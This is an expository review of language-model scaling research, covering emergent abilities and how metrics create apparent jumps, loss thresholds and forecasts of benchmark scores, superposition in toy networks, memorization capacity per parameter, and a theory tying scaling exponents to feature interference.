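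Multiple-choice accuracy has a threshold, since a model earns the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. That probability can rise from 5% to 30% without changing the score if another option stays at 40%. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a quantity that grows steadily with the logarithm of scale becomes a jump from 0 to 1 if the test records only whether it exceeds a fixed value. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, using the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer), the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps deliberately by counting the share of pictures that small image networks reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff. That share rose suddenly as the networks grew, although the error itself fell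 steadily.

### Which jumps survive a smoother score

More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench were measured by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This does not establish that 92% of the jumps would vanish under a different metric, or that the other 8% are genuine. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query several of the models, and they said that language models may still have emergent abilities.

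Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and judged it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were close to chance. But many jumps occurred on classification tasks, where errors can't build up token by token over a long answer, and the smooth loss did not show at what model size the score would rise.

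The scoring explanation works best for long exact-match answers, such as those in arithmetic, and less well for exams. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, by the probability of the correct option. The scores still stayed flat and then rose. The Brier score improved during the flat stretch, but it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A Brier score can therefore improve just because a model becomes less confident in its wrong answers. This may be part of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA.

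Smooth metrics can also be poor guides to the ability people care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble the letters of a word. Token edit distance improved steadily at first, then levelled off, and it correlated poorly with the number of words models got exactly right.

### Thresholds in the loss

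Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each on a fixed number of tokens. They gave all the models the same 12 tests.

Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more data. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the rank correlation between score and loss was −0.996. The other four tests were MMLU, C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, all three large models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

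Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. With plentiful data, a threshold in the loss implies a threshold in size. If L = E + A/N^α, the loss reaches a threshold η when

N = (A/(η − E))^(1/α)

With α = 0.35, if one task's loss threshold is half as far above the irreducible loss as another's, it needs about seven times as many parameters. So abilities can appear at particular model sizes even when loss follows a smooth scaling law.

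This result makes theories of loss more useful for explaining scores, because if size affects scores only through the loss, whatever lowers the loss also accounts for much of the improvement in scores. The value of 2.2 applies only to one mixture of text and one tokenizer, and Du and colleagues cautioned that losses on different corpora are not directly comparable. But they found the same pattern in published results for four LLaMA models from Meta, except early in the training of the largest one.

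*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small models that had to recall earlier sequences. Larger models learned this from fewer training examples, but models of different sizes mostly learned it at about the same loss. Different parts of the skill emerged at different losses, about 0.065 and just over 0.1, so a single loss threshold need not apply to every ability.

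### Forecasting scores from loss

A threshold found after training is of little use for planning the next model. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tried to forecast scores in advance. They trained 104 models, with 0.011 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. One formula predicted the loss from the compute and the number of tokens per parameter. A second predicted the average error over 17 tasks from the loss, L:

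Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error at very high loss, and the fit determines ε, k and γ. The exact-match formula is the special case in which ε and k are 1 and γ is the length of the answer. Using runs that took a twentieth of the compute, Gadre and colleagues predicted the error rates of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their predictions missed the measured error rates by these percentages:

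| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

Forecasts of the averages are far more accurate than forecasts for single tasks, presumably because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The lowest error, 0.05% on the RedPajama average, rose to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left one model with 1.4 billion parameters out of the second fit. They had also selected the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which a model with 0.154 billion parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. This excluded tests such as MMLU, on which models of these sizes were still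 close to guessing and scores could still jump at larger scale.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a formula of this type. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or had no trend.

The choice of text for measuring the loss mattered too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on RedPajama and C4 using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner than the C4 models when the loss was measured on web text, but later when it was measured on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks. On CommonsenseQA, scores both rose and fell as the loss decreased in one group's experiments, but followed a clean trend in the other's, which used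 a different number of answer options.

The 39% could change if the tests were run on other models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but it did show one in the other group's wider range. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might likewise become regular in models larger than 6.9 billion parameters. Still, anyone forecasting a single score has to check first that the task follows a trend.

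### Runs that differ only by chance

Researchers studying scaling usually train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds, varying only the random seed, which sets a network's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that could not.

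The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped. Suppose 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like emergence, and a 16% chance of seeing the reverse. Zhao and colleagues also found a minimum size. Networks with one layer never learned to handle longer numbers, and highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trains one model of each size can see a jump well above the size at which the task first becomes learnable.

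The two groups still appeared when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens, so the scoring rule did not create them.

For a more realistic test, they reset the last attention layer and the language-model head of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored close to 0% on MMLU because they failed to answer in the required format, while the other group scored 25% or more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around or above chance on the same mixture.

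The 80 copies also split into two groups by their loss on the MMLU answers, but their general training losses formed a single smooth peak. Copies with similar average loss could therefore differ greatly in ability, which weakens Du and colleagues' conclusion that models with equal losses perform equally. The two results may still be compatible, since Du and colleagues trained their models fully, while Zhao and colleagues partly reset an existing one. Repeating the experiment with hundreds of large models would be too expensive.

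### Practice on the format of the test

Comparisons between model families are also less reliable because some developers train on material that resembles the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, in which a model trains on the actual test questions. Developers may add instructions and question-answering examples to the training text, or choose their data mixture based on benchmark results.

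Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same exam-style or mathematical data, both gaps shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant. They also reproduced the gaps by fine-tuning only the older models and comparing them with copies without that fine-tuning.

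Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, suggest that the newer models had learned the multiple-choice format. These tests normally measure which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, and newer models had no significant lead when tested this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed, the newer models had a large lead.

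With more fine-tuning on the task, the jumps also gradually disappeared, and much smaller models began to score above chance. This happened even on MMLU, where changing the metric had not removed the jump. The threshold that Du and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect when their models learned to answer multiple-choice questions. But the multiple-choice format cannot be the whole explanation, because GSM8K has no answer options and had the same threshold.

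*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes the effect of test format within a single training run. The model began to complete sentences with the right facts at about 70,000 training steps and to answer open questions at 85,000. It could handle multiple choice at 99,000 steps, but negated multiple choice only at 868,000. It learned to judge whether a statement was true even later, in another stage of training. A model that fails a test may therefore already have the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

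### From average loss to a particular task

A theory of loss can help forecast average scores if the training data stay the same and the average covers many tasks that small models can already do. Even then, researchers have to measure how scores depend on loss, because the theory does not supply ε, k, γ or a threshold. Pretraining loss also cannot explain improvements from later reasoning training or from extra computation during answering, because neither changes the original model's loss.

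Forecasting the score on one task requires the loss on that task's own answers, and the theories differ on how this loss should change. In the quantization model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, so the loss on answers that need the skill should drop when the network acquires it. In the superposition account, features interfere less with each other in a wider network, so the loss should fall more gradually, and sudden jumps should come mainly from the scoring rule. The GPT-3 arithmetic results look more gradual, but the two groups of runs that Zhao and colleagues found under continuous scoring look more like all-or-nothing learning. Both mechanisms may operate, since a network could store many features imprecisely and still fail to learn some rare tasks at all.

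## 2022 to 2025: how a network stores more features than it has dimensions

A space with m dimensions can have at most m directions that are all at right angles to one another. Even large language models have only thousands of dimensions, but they probably have to represent far more features of a text than that, including names, topics, grammatical roles and facts. Superposition lets a model store more of these features, but with some errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how often the features occur together.

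### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in a network so small that they could see from its weights what it had stored. The network takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to restore the list:

h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b) = ReLU(WWᵀx + b)

Row i of the matrix W is the direction w_i that represents feature i. The compressed vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To read feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with w_i, adds a bias b_i, and turns any negative result into zero. If every direction has length 1, the dot product is

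x_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) x_j, summed over all j other than i

The first term is the correct value. The sum is representational interference, which depends on how much the directions overlap (w_i · w_j) and which other features are active.

In the training data, each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. One network had 5 dimensions for 20 features, and its training objective weighted some features more than others. When all the features were active all the time, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. A network without the ReLU does the same however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became rarer. It first placed less important features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and when the features were rare enough, it stored all 20 with overlap.

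The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) shows why rarity matters with the smallest possible case, two features that share one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. If the network stores only the first and always outputs 0 for the second, it makes p errors per input on average. It could instead store the first as +1 and the second as −1, and read them with ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are then correct unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and the network misses both. This happens with probability p², so the network makes 2p² errors per input on average. For p = 0.05, sharing the dimension reduces the average from 0.05 to 0.005. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

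### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues' network arranged the directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. The others are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81. With unit-length directions and no bias, the readings are:

| Feature | Dot product, only feature 1 active | After ReLU | Dot product, features 1 and 3 active | After ReLU |
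|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the two large negative overlaps, leaving two false readings of 0.31. A negative bias can remove those too, and longer direction vectors can restore the correct reading of 1, but weaker signals then shrink. If the bias is just large enough to cancel the false readings, a feature with a value of 0.5 is read as 0.28. The trained networks had a slight negative bias, a compromise between removing false readings and preserving weak signals.

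When features 1 and 3 are both active, the network barely detects them and gives the highest reading to feature 2, which is absent. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, 90% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, so the arrangement works well on most inputs.

One arrangement can change abruptly into another. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer, its neighbours moved towards it, and then the pentagon suddenly became two opposite pairs, with the fifth feature left out. A larger network, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, though Elhage and colleagues suspected that these tidy shapes were partly specific to their toy model. They also found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned.

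### Overlap in a thousand dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, random directions usually overlap only slightly. Suppose two random unit vectors lie in m dimensions, and we rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. Their overlap is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/m on average. With m = 1,000, a typical overlap is the square root of 1/1,000, or about 0.03. Doubling the width m halves the mean squared overlap, and the 2025 theory of scaling builds on this fact.

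Careful arrangement can't improve much on this when features greatly outnumber dimensions. For n unit vectors, the mean squared overlap between different vectors is at least

(n − m)/(m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this quantity, a limit known as the Welch bound. For 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.031, while the worst pair among 50,000 random directions would overlap by about 0.2. The pentagon reaches the minimum for the mean squared overlap, 0.375, compared with 0.5 for random directions in a plane. Its largest overlap is 0.81 in size, well above the Welch bound of 0.61, but that overlap is negative and the ReLU removes it when only one feature is active.

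Suppose that a network with 1,000 dimensions reads one feature while 20 others are active, each with a strength of 1. Each of the 20 adds an error with a mean square of 0.001. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their variances add up to 0.02, so the standard deviation is 0.14. Readings average 1 for active features and 0 for inactive ones. With a cutoff at 0.5, an inactive feature has about one chance in 5,000 of appearing active. Among 50,000 features, that makes about ten false positives alongside the 20 active features. With 2,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the expected number of false positives is about 0.01.

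Real features are correlated, and those that often occur together interfere most if they overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks tended to place such features nearly at right angles and to overlap those that rarely occurred together. A trained network may therefore have less interference than it would if its features pointed in random directions.

The width needed also depends on how the features are read from the vector. Shi and colleagues compare the widths needed to recover every possible combination of k active features. A single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as fast as k², while a procedure that searches for the sparsest combination of features consistent with the vector needs a width proportional only to k log(n/k). It is unclear whether transformer layers can carry out anything like that search.

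### Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. Superposition can explain this, but so can simpler causes. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, one in each, and we rotate both features' directions by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues also describe toy networks with more dimensions than features in which the random starting weights put several features on one neuron.

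The labels people give to neurons are also weak evidence. In one experiment that the survey covers, annotators looked at the sets of sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of the language model BERT, and found a common pattern in 80% of them. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions and in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

To demonstrate superposition, researchers have to show that feature directions overlap and that the features' values can still be recovered. To show that a network has gained capacity, they also have to find more recoverable features than dimensions. This is easy in a toy model because the experimenters chose the features, but in a language model they first have to identify the features.

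### Evidence from language models

The idea predates the toy model. As Shi and colleagues recount, Arora and colleagues proved in 2018, under a simplified model of how text is generated, that the vector for a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for those meanings, with more weight on the more common ones. The vector for "bank" would thus combine a financial direction with a riverside one. Arora's group recovered the separate meanings by sparse coding, a method for finding a long list of directions such that each observed vector is a sum of only a few of them.

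Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to the vectors inside a language model. Each is a network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few entries in a list of many more than m directions. Researchers at Anthropic trained one with about 34 million entries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and roughly 12 million were in use. Some responded to recognizable concepts, such as security flaws in code, and activating selected entries changed the model's output in the expected way. This shows that directions other than individual neurons can carry meaning and affect behaviour.

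It does not show that the model has 12 million features, because the researchers choose the length of the list, and longer lists can split one concept into several narrower ones. The Gemma Scope paper, which describes another large collection, notes that 30 million entries would not establish 30 million features. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

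Some features may not be single directions. Language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, each in a plane. In one experiment, transplanting only the part of a vector that lay in such a plane changed a model's answers almost as much as transplanting the vectors of the whole layer. But another group produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-directional features, so it is still unclear whether the circles are features themselves or are made of one-directional features.

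Overlap also complicates the study of a model's weights, since two features can appear to be connected just because their directions are similar. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) considers this a central problem for understanding a model as a whole, not just its behaviour on a single example.

Vectors must overlap in a language model's output head, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, because 50,257 vectors in 1,600 dimensions can't all be at right angles. Features very likely overlap in the hidden layers too. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people as little known as some of the paper's authors, whose names probably make up less than one token in a million. Sharing dimensions increases the loss least for features this rare. But researchers have no reliable count of the features in a hidden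 layer, so they can't yet calculate how much of a model's loss comes from interference there.

### Counting bits instead of features

Superposition works because only a few features are active at once, so specifying them takes little information. A vector of 1,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold at most 16,000 bits, however the feature directions are arranged. Specifying which 20 of 50,000 features are active takes only about 250 bits, well within that limit. If each feature were instead active half the time, independently of the others, specifying the active ones would take 50,000 bits, which would not fit.

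Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found such a limit when they trained the toy model on small datasets. Their network had 10,000 rare features and two dimensions. When trained on few examples, it stored the examples themselves, spaced evenly around a circle. With unlimited numerical precision, it could memorize any number of suitable examples. But with 1,000 examples of unit length on the circle, neighbours overlap by 0.99998, which rounds to 1 in 16-bit precision. When trained on a large dataset, the network stored five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995.

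A network's lasting knowledge is in its weights, which have their own storage limit. If a model has N parameters of 16 bits each, its weights have at most 2^(16N) possible settings. Each different set of facts needs a different setting to be reproduced correctly, so the model can't store more than 16N bits. Packing the directions more densely doesn't raise this limit, because it doesn't create new settings.

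In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how close real networks come to that limit. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. Because the attributes were random, a model could not guess them from general knowledge. Each person accounted for 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They described the people in ordinary English sentences, trained transformers on the sentences, and calculated the number of stored bits from the loss on the names and attributes alone, so the wording did not count as knowledge.

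When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, of any width and with at least two layers. At that rate, a 100-million-parameter model can learn nearly 4 million such biographies. Rounding the weights to 8 bits had almost no effect, so the models were using about a quarter of the available bits for facts. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

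Capacity also depended on the training data. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a further factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful passages, as a web address might identify a reliable source, reduced that loss to a factor of two.

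Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence therefore contained exactly 704 bits, and with no pattern to learn, the models could predict better than chance only by memorizing. As the datasets grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

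Both figures estimate how much a network stores after training. The maximum could be higher, since a better training method might find a more efficient arrangement. The tasks also differ, because the models had to learn the biographies from varied sentences but only had to reproduce the random sequences. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and uses the link between model size and factual knowledge to estimate the sizes of models that outsiders can't inspect.

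Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more data, the models memorized less about each passage and began to predict new text better. One possible reason is that a full model can save space only by using the same information for many passages. Henighan and colleagues' toy network changed in a similar way, from storing examples to storing features.

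Computing with features also uses parameters. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, and it learned to share neurons among them when the features were rare. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem by Adler and Shavit that limits this kind of computation in networks with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter. Such a network can represent exponentially many features in m dimensions. But if it must be able to compute any chosen set of simple combinations, such as "feature 3 and feature 8 are both active", the number of combinations can grow only about as fast as m²/log m, roughly in line with the number of parameters.

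The capacity results support the quantization model's assumption that the number of things a network can learn is proportional to N. They also suggest that larger models have a lower loss partly because they can store more facts, in addition to having less interference. Doubling a transformer's width roughly quadruples its parameters, so its weights can hold about four times as many facts. It also halves the mean squared overlap between random directions. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the capacity for facts and leaves that overlap unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues found that shape had little effect on loss when N was fixed, which is easier to explain by the capacity of the weights than by overlap alone.

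## 2025: the claim that superposition sets the scaling law

A wider model has more parameters and more room between its feature directions, and either could lower its loss. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, presented at NeurIPS in December 2025, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that much of the improvement comes from the extra room, which reduces interference between crowded features. If so, geometry determines how fast the loss falls, almost regardless of what the text is about.

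If the loss comes from interference, it should fall as 1/m, where m is the model's width. This idea is attractive because it predicts the exponent without any fitting. The surface, eigenvalue and skill theories each leave something to fit, such as the dimension of the surface or the steepness of the frequencies.

### A toy model with a dial

Liu, Liu and Gore used the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses n feature values into m numbers and is trained to restore them. Elhage's group had mostly studied the shapes that the feature directions form. Liu, Liu and Gore asked how the loss falls as m grows while n stays much larger.

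In the training data, feature i is active with probability p_i, independently of the others. An active feature has a random strength between 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a mean square of 4/3. The probabilities add up to k, the average number of features active at once. The loss is the squared error of the restored list, and all features count equally in it, so they differ only in frequency. In the main experiments, p_i was proportional to 1/i^(1+a), as in the quantization model. (The paper writes α for 1 + a, but the Chinchilla formula already uses that letter for something else.)

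Liu, Liu and Gore controlled superposition with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Strong weight decay wipes out the vectors of rare features, because those features appear too seldom for the network to rebuild them. They also used negative values, which push the length of each feature's vector towards 1 and so preserve the rare features. By changing only this setting, they could make the same network store few features or nearly all of them, on the same data.

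After training, most vectors had a length near 0 or near 1, so Liu, Liu and Gore counted a feature as stored if its vector was longer than 1/2. They then divided the count by n to get the fraction of features stored. In weak superposition this fraction is about m/n, because the network stores roughly the m most frequent features and gives them almost separate directions. In strong superposition the fraction is close to 1.

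### Weak superposition: the cost of leaving features out

A network in weak superposition restores the features it has stored almost perfectly and outputs roughly zero for the rest. Each missing feature adds its mean squared strength whenever it is active, so the loss is

L ≈ (4/3) × (p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_n)

This is the same sum as in the quantization model, with dimensions in place of skills. When feature frequencies are proportional to 1/i^(1+a) and the list of features is very long, the sum falls as 1/m^a. The width exponent is therefore a, or α − 1 in the paper's notation, and the trained networks matched this prediction. Other frequency curves, such as an exponential decline, gave no power law. In weak superposition, the scaling law therefore comes from the distribution of feature frequencies in the data.

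Training would not produce this arrangement unless something like weight decay forced it, because the loss is lower when two rare, independent features share a dimension than when one of them is left out.

### Strong superposition: the cost of overlap

Now suppose that the network has stored all n features with vectors of length 1. When it reads an inactive feature, the correct answer is zero, so the whole reading before the bias and the ReLU is interference from the active features. If the overlaps are equally likely to be positive and negative, the squared errors from different features simply add up on average. The squared overlaps average about 1/m, so the mean squared error of the reading is

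(1/m) × (4/3) × (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) = 4k/(3m)

The squared interference depends on the feature frequencies only through their sum, k, so it doesn't matter whether the features active at any moment are a few common ones or a varying selection of rare ones. Doubling the width halves the squared interference in either case. In the experiments, the loss fell approximately as 1/m for a range of fairly even frequency curves, including some for which it did not follow a power law under weak superposition.

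The result is compatible with the claim that a space of m dimensions has room for exponentially many features, because that claim is about how many features fit within a fixed error tolerance. The scaling argument is about how the average error changes with m when the number of features is very large and doesn't change.

Language models have no ReLU at the output. Instead, the softmax function turns the head's scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores would give the correct probabilities q_i, but interference adds a small independent error of variance σ² to each one. If we expand the cross-entropy in powers of these errors, the first-order terms average to zero, which leaves

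excess loss ≈ ½σ²(1 − Σ q_i²)

The excess loss is proportional to 1/m because σ² is. Liu, Liu and Gore also concluded that replacing the ReLU with softmax does not change the scaling.

The exponent cannot stay at 1 when feature frequencies are very uneven, because in the extreme case, where only one feature ever occurs, a network with two dimensions can restore it perfectly. In the experiments, the exponent rose to roughly 2a, or 2(α − 1) in the paper's notation, when the frequencies fell steeply. With a = 1, for instance, doubling the width would cut the loss by about three quarters instead of half.

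The reason for the 2a is less certain. In m dimensions, at most m(m + 1)/2 lines through a point can all meet at the same angle. The trained networks tended towards such evenly spread arrangements, so the loss might come mainly from features ranked below about m²/2. Their total frequency is proportional to 1/(m²)^a, which is 1/m^(2a). Liu, Liu and Gore put a question mark beside this formula in the slides for their conference talk, and the doubt is justified. For a below 1/2, the same sum would fall more slowly than 1/m and come to dominate the loss, yet the measured exponent stayed near 1.

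Weak and strong superposition make very different predictions for features as evenly spread as words. Word frequencies fall roughly as 1/i, so a is about 0. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with exactly those frequencies, the loss relative to its value at a width of 1,000 would be:

| Width | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
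| 4,000 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 8,000 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

### Where the 1/m law begins

The derivation above assumes that the network stores every feature. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied when this happens in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* and found that the 1/m law holds only above a minimum width.

They trained the toy network on 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active on average. When the width was small, the features split into a group with vectors of ordinary length and a group with vectors close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The network still stored more features than it had dimensions. As the width increased, the near-zero group shrank smoothly until it disappeared at a critical width. The loss fell slowly below that width and approximately as 1/m above it.

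The transition comes from a trade-off. Dropping a feature costs about 4p/3, whatever the width. Storing it costs interference, which decreases with width but increases with the number of active features. In wide networks that store everything, the total loss is approximately

L ≈ (2/3) × k² × ln(n/k) / m

The logarithm comes from the negative bias, which must be large enough to suppress interference across all the inactive features but also weakens real signals. Dividing the loss from storing every feature by the loss from dropping them all, 4k/3, gives k × ln(n/k)/(2m). Storing every feature stops being worthwhile when this ratio is no longer small, so the critical width is proportional to k × ln(n/k), with a constant of order 1. For 50 active features out of 10,000, k × ln(n/k) is about 265.

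Whether language models exceed their critical width depends on the total number of features, n, and the number active at once, k, and nobody knows either. With 20 active features out of 50,000, k × ln(n/k) is 156, far below the width of any large model. With 500 out of 10 million, it is about 5,000, and many models would be narrower than that or close to it. Guo and colleagues point to work by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that the loss hit a floor when the networks were narrower than a critical width of this form.

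Uneven frequencies raise the critical width, since the rarest features are the last to get a vector. The unevenness also lowers the loss, which the simplest version of the theory does not predict because it treats all stored features alike, whereas frequent features got more of the space in the trained networks. Guo and colleagues covered only moderate unevenness, and several of their examples used frequencies falling as 1/i^0.2, much flatter than the frequencies of words.

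### Tests on language models

Nobody can list a language model's features, so Liu, Liu and Gore used tokens in their place, which let them compare the vectors in the language-model head directly. They examined four families of public models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters: Meta's OPT, OpenAI's GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen and EleutherAI's Pythia.

The heads had vectors of appreciable length for tens of thousands of tokens but only thousands of dimensions or fewer, so they were in strong superposition by the toy model's standard. The mean squared overlap between the vectors was close to 1/m, although the paper's appendix calls the head data "quite noisy". Token frequencies fell roughly as 1/i, a slow enough decline for the toy model to give an exponent of 1.

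They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text (WikiText, C4, the Pile and BookCorpus) and fitted

L = c/m^b + L_rest

The fit used the same coefficient c and width exponent b for every model. L_rest, the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width, had a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, which makes 18 constants in all. The fitted value of b was 0.91 ± 0.04.

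The Chinchilla results provided another estimate without any new training. In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues used, N grew as m^2.52, with an uncertainty of 0.03 in the exponent. It grew faster than m² because the wider models were also deeper, with depth increasing roughly as m^0.52. If the parameter term of the loss falls as 1/N^0.35, then along this series of models it falls as

1/(m^2.52)^0.35 = 1/m^0.88

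with an uncertainty of 0.06. This inference also explains why scaling looks so expensive when plotted against parameters. If the term falls exactly as 1/m, halving it requires doubling the width. That multiplies N by 2^2.52, or about 5.7, because doubling the width quadruples the size of each layer and the number of layers rises by about 43%. The Chinchilla formula agrees fairly well, since a 5.7-fold increase in N multiplies its parameter term by 0.54.

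Conversely, a width exponent of exactly 1 would imply a parameter exponent of 1/2.52, or about 0.40. The theory therefore treats the puzzling 0.35 as an approximation to this fraction, in which the 2.52 comes from how engineers chose to shape their models.

Both estimates fall about two standard errors below 1, and the quoted errors don't include uncertainty about the form of the equation. The agreement is approximate, but this is not a serious problem for an argument that ignores logarithms, correlations and depth.

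### What the theory implies about limits

If the loss comes from overlap, the power law in width has to end when the model has a dimension for every feature. It should start to bend earlier, because the smallest possible mean squared overlap in m dimensions falls further below 1/m as m approaches the number of features. For 50,257 vectors, it is 10% below 1/m in 5,000 dimensions and half of 1/m in 25,000. If tokens are the right features to count, a model whose width approaches its vocabulary size should improve faster than the power law predicts, then gain nothing more from width. If the hidden layers hold millions of features, the power law would end far beyond any practical width.

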